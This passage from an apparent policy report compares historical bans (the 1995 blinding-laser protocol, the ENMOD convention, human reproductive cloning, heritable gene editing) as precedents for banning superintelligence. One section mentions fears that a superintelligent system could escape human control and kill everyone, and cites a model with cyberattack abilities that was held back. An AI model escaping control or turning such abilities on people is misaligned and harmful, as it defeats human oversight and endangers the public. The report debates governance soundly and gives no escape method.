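Article 4 defines permanent blindness as an irreversible and uncorrectable loss of vision that is seriously disabling and offers no prospect of recovery. A loss counts as seriously disabling if visual acuity with both eyes is below 20/200. A person with 20/200 vision has to stand 20 feet away to see what a person with normal sight can see from 200. An eye specialist told delegates that this was the wrong test, because it measures the kind of blurring cataracts cause, whereas a laser destroys patches of the retina. A few delegations still insisted on a number so that they could tell when someone had broken the rule, and one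 of them added that its weapons designers needed it.

The clause on optical equipment leaves the largest gap. A laser can disable an electronic sensor without hurting anyone, but it passes through binoculars and injures the person using them. Doswald-Beck argues that such an injury would be deliberate, not incidental. But Article 1 does not protect eyes behind binoculars, so a government could defend a weapon by saying it was designed only for use against people looking through them.

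The protocol also leaves out most of what makes an arms treaty enforceable. It does not ban developing or stockpiling the weapons and, as the Federation of American Scientists notes, has no provision for verification, inspections or sanctions. Ten states wanted to ban production. Four objected that this would require verification, which nobody had time to negotiate. Austria's proposed duty to consult over compliance problems also lapsed for lack of time.

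### Why the narrow wording won

The ICRC had proposed a much simpler rule, "Blinding as a method of warfare is prohibited." Most delegations could have accepted a rule against using lasers to blind as a method of warfare. The United States and Britain feared that a soldier who accidentally blinded someone with a rangefinder might face war crimes charges. Britain said it would have to restrict its ordinary lasers, which would make its other weapons less accurate. Germany replied that soldiers had more to fear from being blinded than from being prosecuted.

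Germany probably had the better argument, since criminal law routinely separates accidents from intent and the draft already exempted accidents. But the holdouts had more bargaining power. On October 3 a small group of the states most concerned settled Articles 2 and 3 and presented the result as the only wording possible. Article 1 closely followed the Pentagon's policy of September 1. Many governments said they would have liked a stricter text, but insisting on one could have meant losing the protocol.

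The physics of lasers was also a reason to keep the rule narrow. Light with a wavelength between about 400 and 1,400 nanometers passes through the eye to the retina. The rangefinder on the American M1 tank works at 1,064 nanometers, as do many devices that mark targets for guided weapons. A ban on every laser able to blind would have taken away equipment that modern armies use every day. Negotiators instead defined the forbidden weapon by its designers' purpose, so armies kept their rangefinders and target markers. As a result, one laser can be legal and another with the same beam illegal, and outsiders must largely rely on what a government says a device is for.

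Weeks later, in November 1995, an Army lawyer wrote that the parties to the protocol had meant to prohibit only mass blinding, and that a soldier could still blind an individual enemy. Perry rejected this reading the following May. He acknowledged that the protocol allowed research and production, but said that the Pentagon did not intend to pay for weapons it could not use.

### How preemptive the ban was

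After the protocol's adoption, China's delegate said that this was the first time in history that governments had outlawed an inhumane weapon before it was used. The delegate overlooked the 1868 ban on exploding bullets, and the claim is only roughly true of lasers. In the early 1980s Britain fitted some warships with a laser to dazzle pilots, which Doswald-Beck counts as the only blinding laser that anyone had deployed. American troops took prototypes of two laser weapons to the Gulf War in 1991 but did not use them. In January 1995 the Pentagon sent three experimental lasers to Somalia, where the American commander forbade his troops to dazzle anyone with them.

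Soldiers may also have blinded people with lasers built for other purposes. FAS's *Anti-Personnel Lasers* reports that Iraqi lasers caused more than 4,000 Iranian eye casualties during the war of 1980 to 1988. It suggests that Iraqi crews probably used their tanks' rangefinders, possibly to blind people. The origin of the casualty figure is hard to trace. If it is roughly right, the ban preempted the purpose-built weapon but came after other lasers had injured people's eyes in war, and campaigners already had laser victims to cite. The ICRC's brochure nevertheless relied on soldiers from 1918.

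### Compliance since 1995

The early signs were good, as the LCMS had been cancelled and Norinco appeared to have withdrawn its laser from sale. The protocol entered into force in July 1998. In 2015 Human Rights Watch wrote that blinding lasers had never been produced or used in armed conflict, even by states outside the protocol, and suggested that stigma was part of the reason. ICRC campaigners still cite the protocol as proof that acting early works.

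The most serious allegations since then come from eastern Ukraine. DSIAC's *Russia Reportedly Tests Prohibited Blinding Laser Weaponry in Donbas* (2018) relays Ukrainian reports that Russian-backed forces had injured the eyes of at least six servicemen since 2016. In July 2016 three border guards at a checkpoint near Maryinka were watching enemy positions when they saw a flash. The two using monoculars each suffered burns to one eye, and the one using binoculars suffered burns to both. Kharkiv Human Rights Protection Group's *Russian-controlled militants reportedly use blinding laser weapons against Ukrainian border guards* reports that a guard at the same checkpoint lost 80 percent of the sight in his right eye in October 2018.

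Ukrinform's *OSCE mission says surveillance cams in Zolote get laser-blinded* reports that Ukrainian diplomats invoked Article 1. But the injured guards were looking through optical devices, and a beam that is safe for the naked eye can do damage through a lens. The laser could have been a rangefinder. Nobody has established whether these incidents were violations, accidents or uses of the gap that negotiators left in 1995, because there are no inspectors and no agreed way to investigate.

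Dazzling lasers, which are meant to impair sight only temporarily, have become common. In February 2023 a Chinese ship aimed a laser at a Philippine coast guard vessel. VERA Files, a Philippine news organization, called this a breach of the protocol, which both countries had joined in the 1990s. In November 2025 the crew of the Russian ship Yantar directed lasers at British pilots tracking it, according to the Royal Navy (2025). American forces have dazzlers too. SeaLight, which documents coercion at sea, quotes the American military's view that dazzlers can save lives when used instead of lethal force, and knows of no case in which Americans have aimed them at another country's ships or aircraft.

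The protocol covers only permanent blindness, so these devices are lawful if they were not designed to cause it. But a beam weakens with distance, and any laser that dazzles at long range can blind at close range. In 2009 an American soldier in Iraq lost the sight in one eye in a "friendly fire" laser incident, according to a Wired report cited by Vice. No army is known to have issued its soldiers a weapon openly designed to blind, but lasers that can blind have spread widely.

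### Five reasons to copy the protocol, and an objection

In its 2015 memorandum on autonomous weapons, Human Rights Watch identified five concerns that had helped produce the laser ban and that it thought applied again:

1. **Conscience.** The Martens Clause, a provision in the laws of war since 1899, protects people under "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" where no specific rule exists. The European Parliament condemned blinding in these terms.
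2. **Civilians.** Several delegations feared that the weapons would harm civilians. Switzerland said that nobody had ever lost a war "by remaining human".
3. **Proliferation.** The ICRC warned that a blinding laser would cost no more than a rifle. Its experts expected rich countries to keep their monopoly for 20 to 30 years at most.
4. **Legal clarity.** India and Sweden thought that deliberate blinding was already illegal, but wanted an explicit rule to remove doubt.
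5. **Legitimate technology.** Japan, Italy and others wanted to protect useful lasers, and the ban did protect them. Laser eye surgery later became routine.

The third reason probably mattered most to armies, because they could expect to be better off if nobody had the weapon than if everybody did. The second reason is the weakest parallel, since the ICRC had built its case mainly around injuries to soldiers.

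Skeptics object that governments gave up little of value, as states usually do when they renounce weapons. Even Human Rights Watch concedes that blinding lasers would not have been a groundbreaking addition to warfare. They need a clear line of sight, smoke and dust weaken them, and an operator cannot easily tell whether the beam has hit anyone. But American military studies in the early 1980s called laser weapons "highly effective force multipliers", and by 1992 the Army, the Marine Corps and the special forces had all drawn up requirements for small ones. The Army was ready to buy thousands. The campaign seems to have tipped a close decision, which is more than the skeptics allow, but it did not have to persuade a great power to give up a weapon it considered vital.

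### Raising the alarm about superintelligence

In 1989 eye doctors knew what a laser does to a retina, but it was unclear whether armies would build the weapon. Companies say openly that they are trying to build superintelligence, but experts disagree about what it would do, and a meeting of surgeons cannot settle that disagreement. The feared harm, a loss of control over the system, is also abstract, because the system does not exist and there is nothing to photograph.

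If the laser campaigners had failed in Vienna, the first blinded soldiers would have strengthened the case for a ban, and governments could have adopted one then. People who expect a superintelligent system to escape control and kill everyone think there would be no second chance. That is a strong reason to act early, but it also means that the event most likely to convince governments would come too late. Campaigners for a ban on superintelligence therefore have to persuade governments with evidence from weaker systems.

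Their best recent example is Anthropic's Mythos, with its ability to carry out cyberattacks. Like Norinco's leaflet, it showed that a distant prospect had become a product. It is hard to tell how much it contributed to the lawmakers' warnings, the draft bills and the calls for restraint at the UN. Mythos also demonstrated a dangerous ability, but no loss of control. Because Anthropic held the model back, a minister could conclude either that AI is becoming dangerous or that companies can manage the danger. So far neither the US nor the British government has reversed its position as the Pentagon did in 1995.

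Norinco's laser made a ban more attractive to Americans, who stood to lose their eyesight and had little to gain. But in AI, news that a rival is ahead is more often a reason to go faster, because governments expect the leader to gain a great deal.

Comparing AI to nuclear weapons does not support a ban in the way that comparing blinding lasers to poison gas did. Governments had already outlawed gas, so that comparison placed lasers in a class of banned weapons. The nuclear comparison conveys the scale of the danger, since everyone knows what happened at Hiroshima. But several governments still keep nuclear weapons and regard them as the foundation of their security, so a leader who hears that AI is like the bomb may well want it first. The comparison also suggests a weapon that its owner can control, which advocates of a ban dispute. Germ weapons, which American officials thought hard to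 control, are a closer match for the advocates' fear. Even that comparison would persuade only people who already believe that a superintelligent system could escape human control, whereas nobody in 1994 needed persuading that a laser could blind.

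## Setting the scope of a ban: the convention on environmental modification

Negotiators kept the laser ban narrow by tying it to the weapon designers' purpose. The environmental modification convention (ENMOD) is narrow because it bans hostile changes to the weather, the oceans or the Earth's crust only if the effects are large enough. The United States had already tried this kind of warfare on a small scale, and its defense officials proposed the threshold partly to keep that option.

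### Rainmaking over the Ho Chi Minh trail

North Vietnam supplied its forces in the South along dirt roads through Laos, which turned to mud in the summer monsoon. In 1966 the Pentagon's research office proposed prolonging the mud by causing more rain. Lieutenant Colonel Ed Soyster later explained the method to senators in a secret briefing, since published in the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Weather Modification* (1974). Aircraft dropped burning cartridges of silver and lead iodide into the rising air inside a cloud. The particles made supercooled droplets freeze, releasing heat that strengthened the updraft and drew in more moist air. The cloud grew quickly and then collapsed into a shower.

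The Air Force flew 2,602 of these missions between March 1967 and July 1972, at a cost of about $3.6 million a year. The Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that they raised rainfall by up to 30 percent in limited areas. But there were too few ground stations to measure the effect, and Soyster called the results "limited and unverifiable". Dennis Doolin, a Pentagon official at the same briefing, doubted that anyone on the ground could tell 23 inches of rain from 21.

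Doolin handled East Asian affairs at the Pentagon, yet he first heard of the operation from a column by the journalist Jack Anderson. The Texas Observer (1972) dates Anderson's first report to 1971. Senator Claiborne Pell of Rhode Island then asked the Pentagon about it. According to Science for the People's *Weather Modification and War*, Pell waited three months to hear that the information was classified, and published the whole correspondence. In April 1972 Laird, still defense secretary, told senators that the United States had never carried out such an operation over North Vietnam. He corrected this in a letter in January 1974, because aircraft had seeded clouds there in 1967 and 1968.

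The Senate had already voted overwhelmingly in July 1973 to ask the government to negotiate a treaty. Pell's draft had no threshold. It banned any use of rain, hail, lightning, fog, earthquakes or ocean currents as a weapon, as well as research aimed at such weapons.

### Where the threshold came from

The executive branch disagreed about how much to give up. Guhin, in *Memorandum From Michael Guhin of the National Security Council Staff*, briefed Kissinger in August 1974 on three options:

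1. Accept no limits.
2. Ban military uses with long-term, widespread or especially severe effects, which would leave armies free to make rain and fog for tactical purposes.
3. Ban all hostile uses.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff preferred the first option but could accept the second, which they thought would not seriously damage America's military position. The defense secretary's office wanted the second. The State Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency wanted the third. Guhin warned that critics would say the second option banned everything except "the things we know how to do and have done".

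Robert Ellsworth of the Defense Department admitted in private that the United States lacked the technology for most of what the second option would prohibit, according to the National Security Council's *Minutes of a Senior Review Group Meeting*. Kissinger asked whether one could start an earthquake in Nevada and send it to Siberia, and Ellsworth said no.

In *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, Kissinger told President Ford that the military case for keeping rainmaking "does not appear very strong". He recommended the threshold anyway, because other countries could reasonably verify a ban on large effects but might never detect a little extra rain. This was a fair point, since the Air Force could not verify the results of its own rainmaking. Ford approved the recommendation.

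The Soviet Union had meanwhile brought a much broader draft to the UN. *A Sleeping Giant*, Jarose's 2024 article on the convention's history and meaning, notes that this draft would have banned developing the techniques as well as using them. The draft's examples included burning vegetation and altering rivers to cause floods. It is unclear how the Americans persuaded the Soviets to drop it. On August 21, 1975, the two governments submitted identical drafts built around the Pentagon's threshold, much as a Pentagon policy later supplied the core of the laser protocol.

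Other governments tried to clarify the threshold or remove it. They obtained agreed definitions, a committee of experts and regular reviews, but, according to UNODA's *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use*, they never reached consensus on removing the threshold. The General Assembly approved the convention by 96 votes to 8, with 30 abstentions, whereas no country had voted against the Biological Weapons Convention five years earlier.

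### Article I, phrase by phrase

The convention's full text is in FAS's *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use*. Article I begins by ruling out "military or any other hostile use", so it also applies to hostile acts outside a war. It restricts only use, so a government may develop and keep the means to modify the environment. Article II defines environmental modification techniques as ways of changing the Earth or outer space "through the deliberate manipulation of natural processes".

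To fall under the ban, an operation's effects must be "widespread, long-lasting or severe", so it needs to meet only one of the three tests. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, Additional Protocol I, protects the environment in similar words but joins them with "and", and its drafters took "long-term" to mean a decade or more. ENMOD's negotiators recorded less demanding definitions in a set of Understandings. Governments rely on these Understandings, although Carter (1978), in *Convention on the Hostile Use of Environmental Modification Techniques*, told the Senate that they are part of the negotiating record and not of the treaty itself.

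The effects must also be "the means of destruction, damage or injury". So harm has to occur, and the altered environment has to be the weapon. Jarose explains that gunners whose artillery fire accidentally sets off a landslide have not violated ENMOD.

Finally, the ban covers only harm to "any other State Party". Countries outside the convention get no protection, because most negotiators thought that protecting them would leave them no reason to join. Article I also does not cover what a government does to its own territory. Argentina called Iraq's burning of oil wells during the 1991 Gulf War a clear-cut example of the conduct that ENMOD prohibits, but Iraq was not a party to the convention.

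### Testing a rainmaking operation

Suppose one party repeated the Laos operation against another party's supply roads. The use would plainly be hostile, and cloud seeding manipulates a natural process. Soyster's figures can be used to test the effects against each of the three terms.

| Term | Negotiators' definition | The rainmaking | Does it cross the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widespread | An area on the scale of several hundred square kilometers | At best, a storm 20 miles across, or about 810 square kilometers | Yes in ideal conditions; probably not for one isolated cloud |
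| Long-lasting | Months, or about a season | Usually half an hour, six hours at most | No for one flight; arguably yes for a campaign that keeps roads soaked for months |
| Severe | Serious or significant disruption or harm to people, resources or other assets | Analysts expected no significant danger to life or health; in June 1971 the Air Force counted 46 cases of significant water damage to routes | Arguable |

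The answer depends on whether one counts each flight separately, as a government defending itself would, or the whole campaign together, as its accuser would. The definitions do not settle which is right.

Another of the Understandings, however, lists earthquakes, tsunamis, and changes in climate or weather patterns, including precipitation, and presumes that anyone who causes them for hostile purposes will cross the threshold. On that basis, hostile rainmaking is illegal without anyone having to measure its effects, though a few extra showers may be too little to count as a change in weather patterns. A season-long campaign on the scale of the one in Laos would probably break the treaty, but an afternoon of cloud seeding probably would not. The threshold therefore did not exempt rainmaking as clearly as the Pentagon had wanted.

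### Research, peaceful use and complaints

Article III does not restrict peaceful uses and commits the parties to exchanging scientific information about them. Research stayed unrestricted partly because nobody could separate peaceful work from military work. Robert Ingersoll of the State Department told Kissinger's meeting that it was impossible to tell which purpose such research served. Howard Taubenfeld, a legal scholar who testified at Pell's hearings, pointed out that the Soviet military fired shells and rockets to protect crops from hail, and that American forces lent aircraft for drought relief. The Pentagon also had a military reason to keep research unrestricted. A 1974 Department of Defense study called continued research essential if the United States was to avoid a technological surprise.

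A party that suspects a violation can ask the UN secretary-general for a committee of experts, which must be convened within a month. Any party may appoint an expert. The committee reports on the facts but does not vote on matters of substance. A party can also complain to the Security Council, which may investigate. If the Council decides that a violation has harmed a country, the other parties must assist that country on request. The Council is the weak point because the United States, Russia, China and Britain are parties to ENMOD and can veto its decisions.

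In 1984 the first review conference noted with satisfaction that no party had needed the complaint procedures, according to a report on vLex. No party appears to have filed a formal complaint since. ENMOD has 78 parties, and 16 of its 48 signatories have never ratified it. The parties held a second review conference in 1992. When the UN asked in 2013 whether they wanted a third, fewer than the required ten said yes, according to the ICRC's *1976 Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Hostile Use* (2026). Interest has since revived slightly, with Nigeria and European Union member states pledging in October 2024 to consider joining, according to Murphy and Obregón Gieseken's *ENMOD* (2026).

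### Did it prevent anything?

No government has turned hurricanes or tidal waves into weapons, and ENMOD's defenders can argue that it deserves some of the credit. People feared such weapons in 1974, when the Soviet delegate Yakov Malik warned the UN about redirected hurricanes, holes in the ozone layer and melted ice caps. Banning the use of such weapons also gave armies less reason to pay for them.

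But governments' inability to make such weapons work explains the record better. The Pentagon's 1974 study found no militarily useful way to alter the oceans, the land or the upper atmosphere, and rated the state of the art as minimal even for fog and rain. It found little military use in changing the climate, because the size of the effect was unpredictable and other countries would probably notice. The United States had already renounced hostile climate modification in July 1972, as FAS notes, two years before it began talks with the Soviet Union. ENMOD did not restrict research, so governments could lawfully have gone on to develop the weapons. None is known to have succeeded, which suggests that scientific limits mattered more than the law.

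The treaty does cover at least one thing an army can actually do, despite critics' claims that it covers nothing of the kind. In 1992 the parties agreed that hostile use of herbicides violates ENMOD if it upsets the ecological balance of a region and so causes effects above the treaty's threshold. American forces had already shown that an army can use herbicides this way by spraying large areas of Vietnamese jungle. The parties based their conclusion on one answer that an American delegate had given to a British question in 1976.

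Jarose argues that the same logic extends to burning forests and poisoning water on a large scale. Some governments agreed in 1992. Others said that ENMOD covered both exotic future technologies and herbicides, and Canada's delegate noted this combination with some exasperation. Jarose's reading is more consistent, but the parties have not adopted it.

### Solar geoengineering

The current argument is over solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, for instance with particles released in the stratosphere. Jarose cites work on it among the attempts to make ENMOD more meaningful by identifying new technologies that could cause harm on the scale the treaty covers. Solar geoengineering would deliberately change the atmosphere, its effects would be widespread and probably long-lasting, and the Understandings list changes in climate. A party that used it to ruin another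 party's harvests would clearly breach the treaty.

However, a government is much more likely to try solar geoengineering as a way to limit global warming, and Article III protects peaceful use. The negotiators also recorded that ENMOD does not decide whether a peaceful project is lawful under other rules. If the rains then failed in a neighboring country, that country would have to show that the project was hostile. It could argue that continuing after the damage became obvious was a hostile act. But Article I requires the environmental effects to be the means of doing damage, which fits an attack better than indifference to harm. ENMOD therefore probably forbids solar geoengineering as a weapon but does little about disputes over the side effects of peaceful projects, which are more likely.

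Taubenfeld foresaw this problem in 1974. He thought that peaceful projects that spoiled other countries' weather could be at least as harmful as a major wartime use of weather modification, and more likely to cause conflict. He feared that a treaty limited to weapons would lull people into believing they had dealt with the danger.

### What a high threshold buys

A high threshold wins agreement by narrowing what a ban covers. Here it won over the Pentagon, which gave up techniques it did not have, but it probably made other governments harder to persuade. The State Department had warned that a complete ban might be the only basis for successful negotiations, and many delegations disliked the threshold. A complete ban would clearly have covered rainmaking, but the Joint Chiefs would have resisted it, and nobody could have checked whether armies were complying.

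Governments that accept a narrow treaty often hope to widen it later. ENMOD's parties widened theirs once, to cover herbicides. Two decades later, fewer than ten of them wanted to meet again.

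## Bans on civilian science: human reproductive cloning

The campaign against human reproductive cloning targeted peaceful science, which ENMOD did not restrict. This makes cloning the closest precedent for forbidding researchers to create something with no military purpose. Almost every government said it wanted a ban. They failed to agree on a treaty, but there is still no confirmed case of anyone cloning a human being.

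### One technique, two purposes

Biologists usually clone an animal by removing the nucleus, which holds the DNA, from an egg and inserting the nucleus of an ordinary body cell. An electric pulse helps the parts fuse, and if the egg starts to develop, they transfer the embryo to a surrogate mother (Dushyanthen, 2026, *30 years since Dolly the sheep was born*). The offspring has nearly the same DNA as the animal that supplied the body cell. Scottish scientists used this method to produce Dolly, a sheep born in July 1996 and the first mammal cloned from an adult's cell.

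In human reproductive cloning, a doctor would transfer a cloned embryo to a woman's womb so that she could give birth to a child. In research cloning, often called therapeutic cloning, scientists take stem cells from the embryo when it is a few days old, which destroys the embryo. They hoped to grow these cells into tissue that a patient's immune system would accept. Langlois (2017) points out in *The global governance of human cloning* that for people who believe human life begins at fertilization, research cloning is reproductive too. The two procedures are identical until the embryo exists, and the treaty later failed because of that overlap.

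### The first bans

A few legislatures acted long before Dolly. The Australian state of Victoria banned human cloning in 1984. According to Relias Media's *Twinning/cloning laws are more regulated elsewhere*, the law was so vague that it caused funding problems for gene therapy research, and legislators had to rewrite it several years later. Germany passed its Embryo Protection Act in 1990.

The scientists who cloned Dolly the sheep announced her birth in February 1997. President Clinton called human cloning "morally unacceptable" and barred federal funding for it. Britain's fertility regulator said that the technique required a license and that it would not grant one for treatment, according to *Using a moot to develop students' understanding of human cloning*. Denmark passed a law on human cloning the same year. Israel banned human cloning in 1998 for an initial five years while a committee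 studied the subject, its delegate said in the United Nations' *Summary record of the 27th meeting* (2001).

The Pro-Life Alliance, an anti-abortion group, argued in court that Britain's 1990 law on embryos covered only those created by fertilization, and so did not cover clones. A judge agreed in November 2001, and Parliament passed a separate ban on reproductive cloning within three weeks. Many countries' laws have a similar weakness today. Langlois notes that most of them name the technique that produced Dolly, so they may not cover newer methods.

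In January 1998, 19 European countries signed the Council of Europe's *Additional Protocol to the Convention for the Protection of Human Rights* (1998), which Laurance, in the Independent, called the first binding international ban on human cloning. The protocol prohibits any attempt to create a human being genetically identical to another, living or dead, but allows the cloning of cells for research. Britain did not sign because it had not signed the parent convention. By 2017 only 23 of the council's 47 members had ratified the protocol. Turkey ratified it later that year.

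By 2001 several people on the fringes of science were promising to clone a baby. Three of them appeared at a workshop in Washington on August 7. The National Research Council's *Scientific and Medical Aspects of Human Reproductive Cloning* (2002) describes their work as privately funded, outside universities and likely to take place outside the United States. RFE/RL reported that France's health minister called on Italy to bar the doctor Severino Antinori, a prominent would-be cloner, from practicing medicine. In a letter also dated August 7, France and Germany asked the UN to start work on a treaty.

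### How a shared aim produced no treaty

France and Germany proposed banning only reproductive cloning because they thought a narrow subject would win quick agreement. The General Assembly set up a committee in December 2001 without a vote. Christian Much, the German legal adviser, told C-Fam, a group that opposes embryo research, that research cloning worried him too, but "we want to win the race against irresponsible scientists" (*UN Begins Considering “Clone and Kill” Convention*).

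The United States, Spain, Costa Rica and others wanted to ban every kind of cloning that creates a human embryo. The American delegate told the United Nations in October 2002 that a ban on reproductive cloning would be hard to enforce if laboratories could lawfully make cloned embryos. Other supporters of a total ban feared that a treaty banning only reproductive cloning would implicitly approve of creating embryos in order to destroy them. Germany's delegate, Christian Much, replied that insisting on a total ban could prevent agreement on a reproductive cloning ban, which everyone wanted. Liechtenstein's delegate added that a narrow treaty would benefit even the countries that wanted a total ban, since they could keep stricter laws at home.

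Britain began licensing research cloning in 2004, and no one there is known to have tried to bring a clone to birth. That is some evidence against the enforcement argument, although a cloned embryo in a laboratory could lead to a pregnancy if someone transferred it to a womb. The moral objection was much harder to bargain over. Governments that wanted a stronger laser protocol accepted a weak one because it at least protected some soldiers, but opponents of embryo research could see a narrow cloning treaty as worse than no treaty.

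By autumn 2003, 45 countries were sponsoring the broad version and 14, including China, Japan and Britain, were sponsoring a narrow one. On November 6, Iran, acting for the Islamic countries, moved to postpone the debate for two years. The motion passed by 80 votes to 79, with 15 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning*. As a result, the General Assembly's legal committee never voted on either draft. The Assembly shortened the delay to one year, but in late 2004 delegates settled for writing a non-binding declaration.

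The UN General Assembly adopted the Declaration on Human Cloning on March 8, 2005, by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. The declaration asks countries to ban all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity" and with protecting human life. A government could read that as a ban on all human cloning or as permission to decide for itself which forms are incompatible. The United States, Italy and Mexico voted for the declaration, while Britain, China, India, Japan, Brazil and Canada voted against it. France and Germany had started the process together, but Germany voted in favor and France against.

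The countries that voted against the text still opposed reproductive cloning. The Progress Educational Trust reported that Britain and many others voted no because the text did not explicitly allow research cloning. They said the text would not affect work already under way.

Later attempts to revive the treaty also failed. Live Science's *Ban Cloning or Prepare for Consequences* reports that a 2007 United Nations University study found that a binding ban on reproductive cloning had the best political prospects if each country remained free to permit research. UNESCO, the UN's scientific and cultural agency, then considered the idea for four years. Langlois, who attended some of the meetings, records that its working group recommended a convention in 2008, dropped the recommendation in 2009 and returned to it in 2010. When Germany and Brazil called a convention premature in 2010, a committee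 member asked why they had thought one timely in 2001. UNESCO dropped the matter in 2011. By then research cloning had become less important because researchers could make stem cells from adult cells without creating embryos, but governments still did not want to repeat the earlier dispute.

### Where cloning a person is illegal

Published counts of countries that ban reproductive cloning by law range from about 46 (the Center for Genetics and Society's *Human Cloning Policies*) to 60 (the center's director, Marcy Darnovsky, in a radio report by Rovner). Both counts are years old, and the total depends on whether one includes regulations and professional guidelines. *Variations and voids*, a 2004 survey of 30 countries, found that recent rules had only a ban on reproductive cloning in common. Seventeen of the countries did not allow research cloning, and the other 13 potentially did. At that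 time, China relied on ministerial rules and India on guidelines.

The United States is the largest gap, with no federal law against cloning a person, only limits on federal funding. The New Atlantis' *State Laws on Human Cloning* (2015) lists 17 states that clearly prohibit reproductive cloning, seven of which also prohibit research cloning. Congress began considering bills within weeks of the Dolly announcement but has enacted none. The Congressional Research Service's *Human Cloning* describes the same division that split the UN. Supporters of a total ban argued that any cloning research would inevitably lead to a cloned baby, while critics argued that the ban would deprive patients of new treatments.

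The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tried to fill the gap in 1998 by announcing in a letter that anyone wanting to clone a human being needed its permission, which it would refuse because of unresolved safety questions. The New Atlantis (2015) objects that the agency sent the letter only to institutional review boards and took no further action. That is a little unfair, since the FDA's *Use of Cloning Technology to Clone a Human Being* mentions further warning letters in 2001. But nobody has tested in court whether a law on drugs and medical products covers cloning.

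### Why nobody has done it

Lin (2026) writes in *Legal, ethical and moral dilemma of human cloning* that there is no scientific evidence of successful human reproductive cloning. In December 2002 Clonaid, a company linked to the Raelian religious movement, announced the birth of a cloned girl but never produced proof. The other would-be cloners of 2001 produced no proof either.

The danger to the child is the best-documented explanation. Dolly was born after 277 attempts, according to Vanguardia's *Dolly, la oveja que hizo pensar al mundo* (2026). Monkeys are a better guide to humans, and no one managed to clone them by Dolly's method until a Chinese team announced two macaques in January 2018. Axios' *Remember Dolly?* (2018) reports that the team transferred 79 embryos made with cells from macaque fetuses. The abstract of the team's paper, quoted on the annotation site Hypothesis, also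 gives the results with adult cells, which were much worse. *Cloning of a gene-edited macaque monkey by somatic cell nuclear transfer* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2019) and Scientific American's *Meet ReTro, the First Cloned Rhesus Monkey to Reach Adulthood* describe later experiments.

| Experiment | Surrogate mothers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Macaques from fetal cells, 2018 | 21 | 6 pregnancies, 2 healthy babies |
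| Macaques from adult cells, 2018 | 42 | 22 pregnancies, 2 babies that soon died |
| Macaques from a gene-edited monkey, 2019 | 65 | 5 babies |
| Rhesus monkeys, standard method, published 2024 | 96 | 1 live birth; the baby died within a day |
| Rhesus monkeys with placenta cells from ordinary embryos, published 2024 | 7 | 2 pregnancies, 1 healthy baby |

Cloning a living adult would require adult cells. If a human attempt had the same results as the adult-cell half of the 2018 monkey experiment, 42 women would serve as surrogates, two babies would be born, and both would die. The British biologist Robin Lovell-Badge called even the other, more successful half "so hazardous and unsafe" that he doubted it was justified in monkeys. The last row of the table shows that the odds can improve, but it is based on only one healthy animal.

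Demand is also low. Hi-News.ru's *Почему ученые до сих пор не клонировали человека* (2026) argues that danger, inefficiency and a lack of need held back human cloning more than ethics or bans did. Most infertile couples can use IVF, with donated eggs or sperm if necessary. But some pet owners pay companies tens of thousands of dollars to clone their dogs and cats, and a few bereaved parents would probably pay far more to clone a child who had died.

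Scientists were almost united against reproductive cloning. Lorenzi's *Ban reproductive cloning, scientists urge UN* reported that 63 academies of science had called for a universal ban in a declaration for the UN committee. They also asked governments to allow research cloning, so they were giving up very little of their own work. Mu-ming Poo, whose institute cloned the macaques, said in 2018 that his team had no intention of extending the work to humans and that society would not permit it. The political scientist Andrea Bonnicksen argued that the loss of federal funding makes most American scientists cautious. These pressures affect people who need grants and a good reputation, but they had little effect on the privately funded outsiders of 2001.

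Moral revulsion helped bring about the bans and kept respectable clinics away from cloning, but it cannot be relied on alone to prevent it. Many people recoiled from IVF before the first IVF baby was born in 1978, and then got used to it. According to the Center for Genetics and Society, some advocates of human cloning hoped to produce a child before a global ban was in place, expecting opposition to weaken once the child existed.

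Technical difficulty is the only one of these explanations that could plausibly have been enough to prevent cloning without any law, at least until now. It stopped even people willing to ignore public disapproval. It also strengthened the other controls, because a cloner would need many eggs and dozens of surrogates, and it is hard to recruit that many women in secret. Many US states had no ban, and no cloned baby appeared there, which is rough evidence that technical difficulty was enough, though the FDA's warnings may also have deterred attempts. If cloning became as safe as IVF, preventing it would depend mostly on law and clinic licensing, which have never been tested under those conditions.

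### The gene-edited babies of 2018

A similar norm, against altering human DNA in ways that children can inherit, did face such a test. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist at a university in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had altered in this way when they were embryos. He had used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to disable the gene for CCR5, a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. The girls' father had HIV, but doctors already had a safe way to keep a father's infection from reaching his children.

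Several rules stood against the experiment:

- Chinese health ministry rules from 2003 prohibited the genetic manipulation of embryos for reproduction, but set no specific criminal penalty.
- Article 13 of the European biomedicine convention, quoted in the Center for Genetics and Society's *Council of Europe Convention on Biomedicine and Human Rights, 1998*, rules out interventions that aim to change the genome of descendants. China is not a party.
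- At an international summit in 2015, the scientific organizers said it would be irresponsible to edit embryos for pregnancy until the safety issues were resolved and there was broad societal consensus.

The third rule closely resembles the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which also makes permission depend on safety and public support. The rule's history shows a risk of conditional bans. In 2017 a committee of the US National Academies concluded that clinical trials of heritable genome editing might one day be acceptable under strict conditions. He Jiankui cited that report in support of his plans, although he had not met the conditions, and nobody was responsible for deciding whether a researcher had.

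Chinese investigators later said that He Jiankui had raised the money himself, forged an ethics review and arranged for other people to take blood tests in place of the prospective fathers. He recruited eight couples, and two pregnancies resulted. Several foreign scientists knew of his plans. Some objected privately, but none spoke out publicly.

More than a hundred Chinese scientists condemned the work within a day or so, and his university dismissed him. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison for illegal medical practice and fined him three million yuan. Two colleagues received lighter sentences. A group of prominent researchers, including one of CRISPR's inventors, called for a global moratorium on editing embryos for pregnancy. In 2021 China made it a crime to implant an edited or cloned human embryo, with up to seven years in prison for the worst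 cases.

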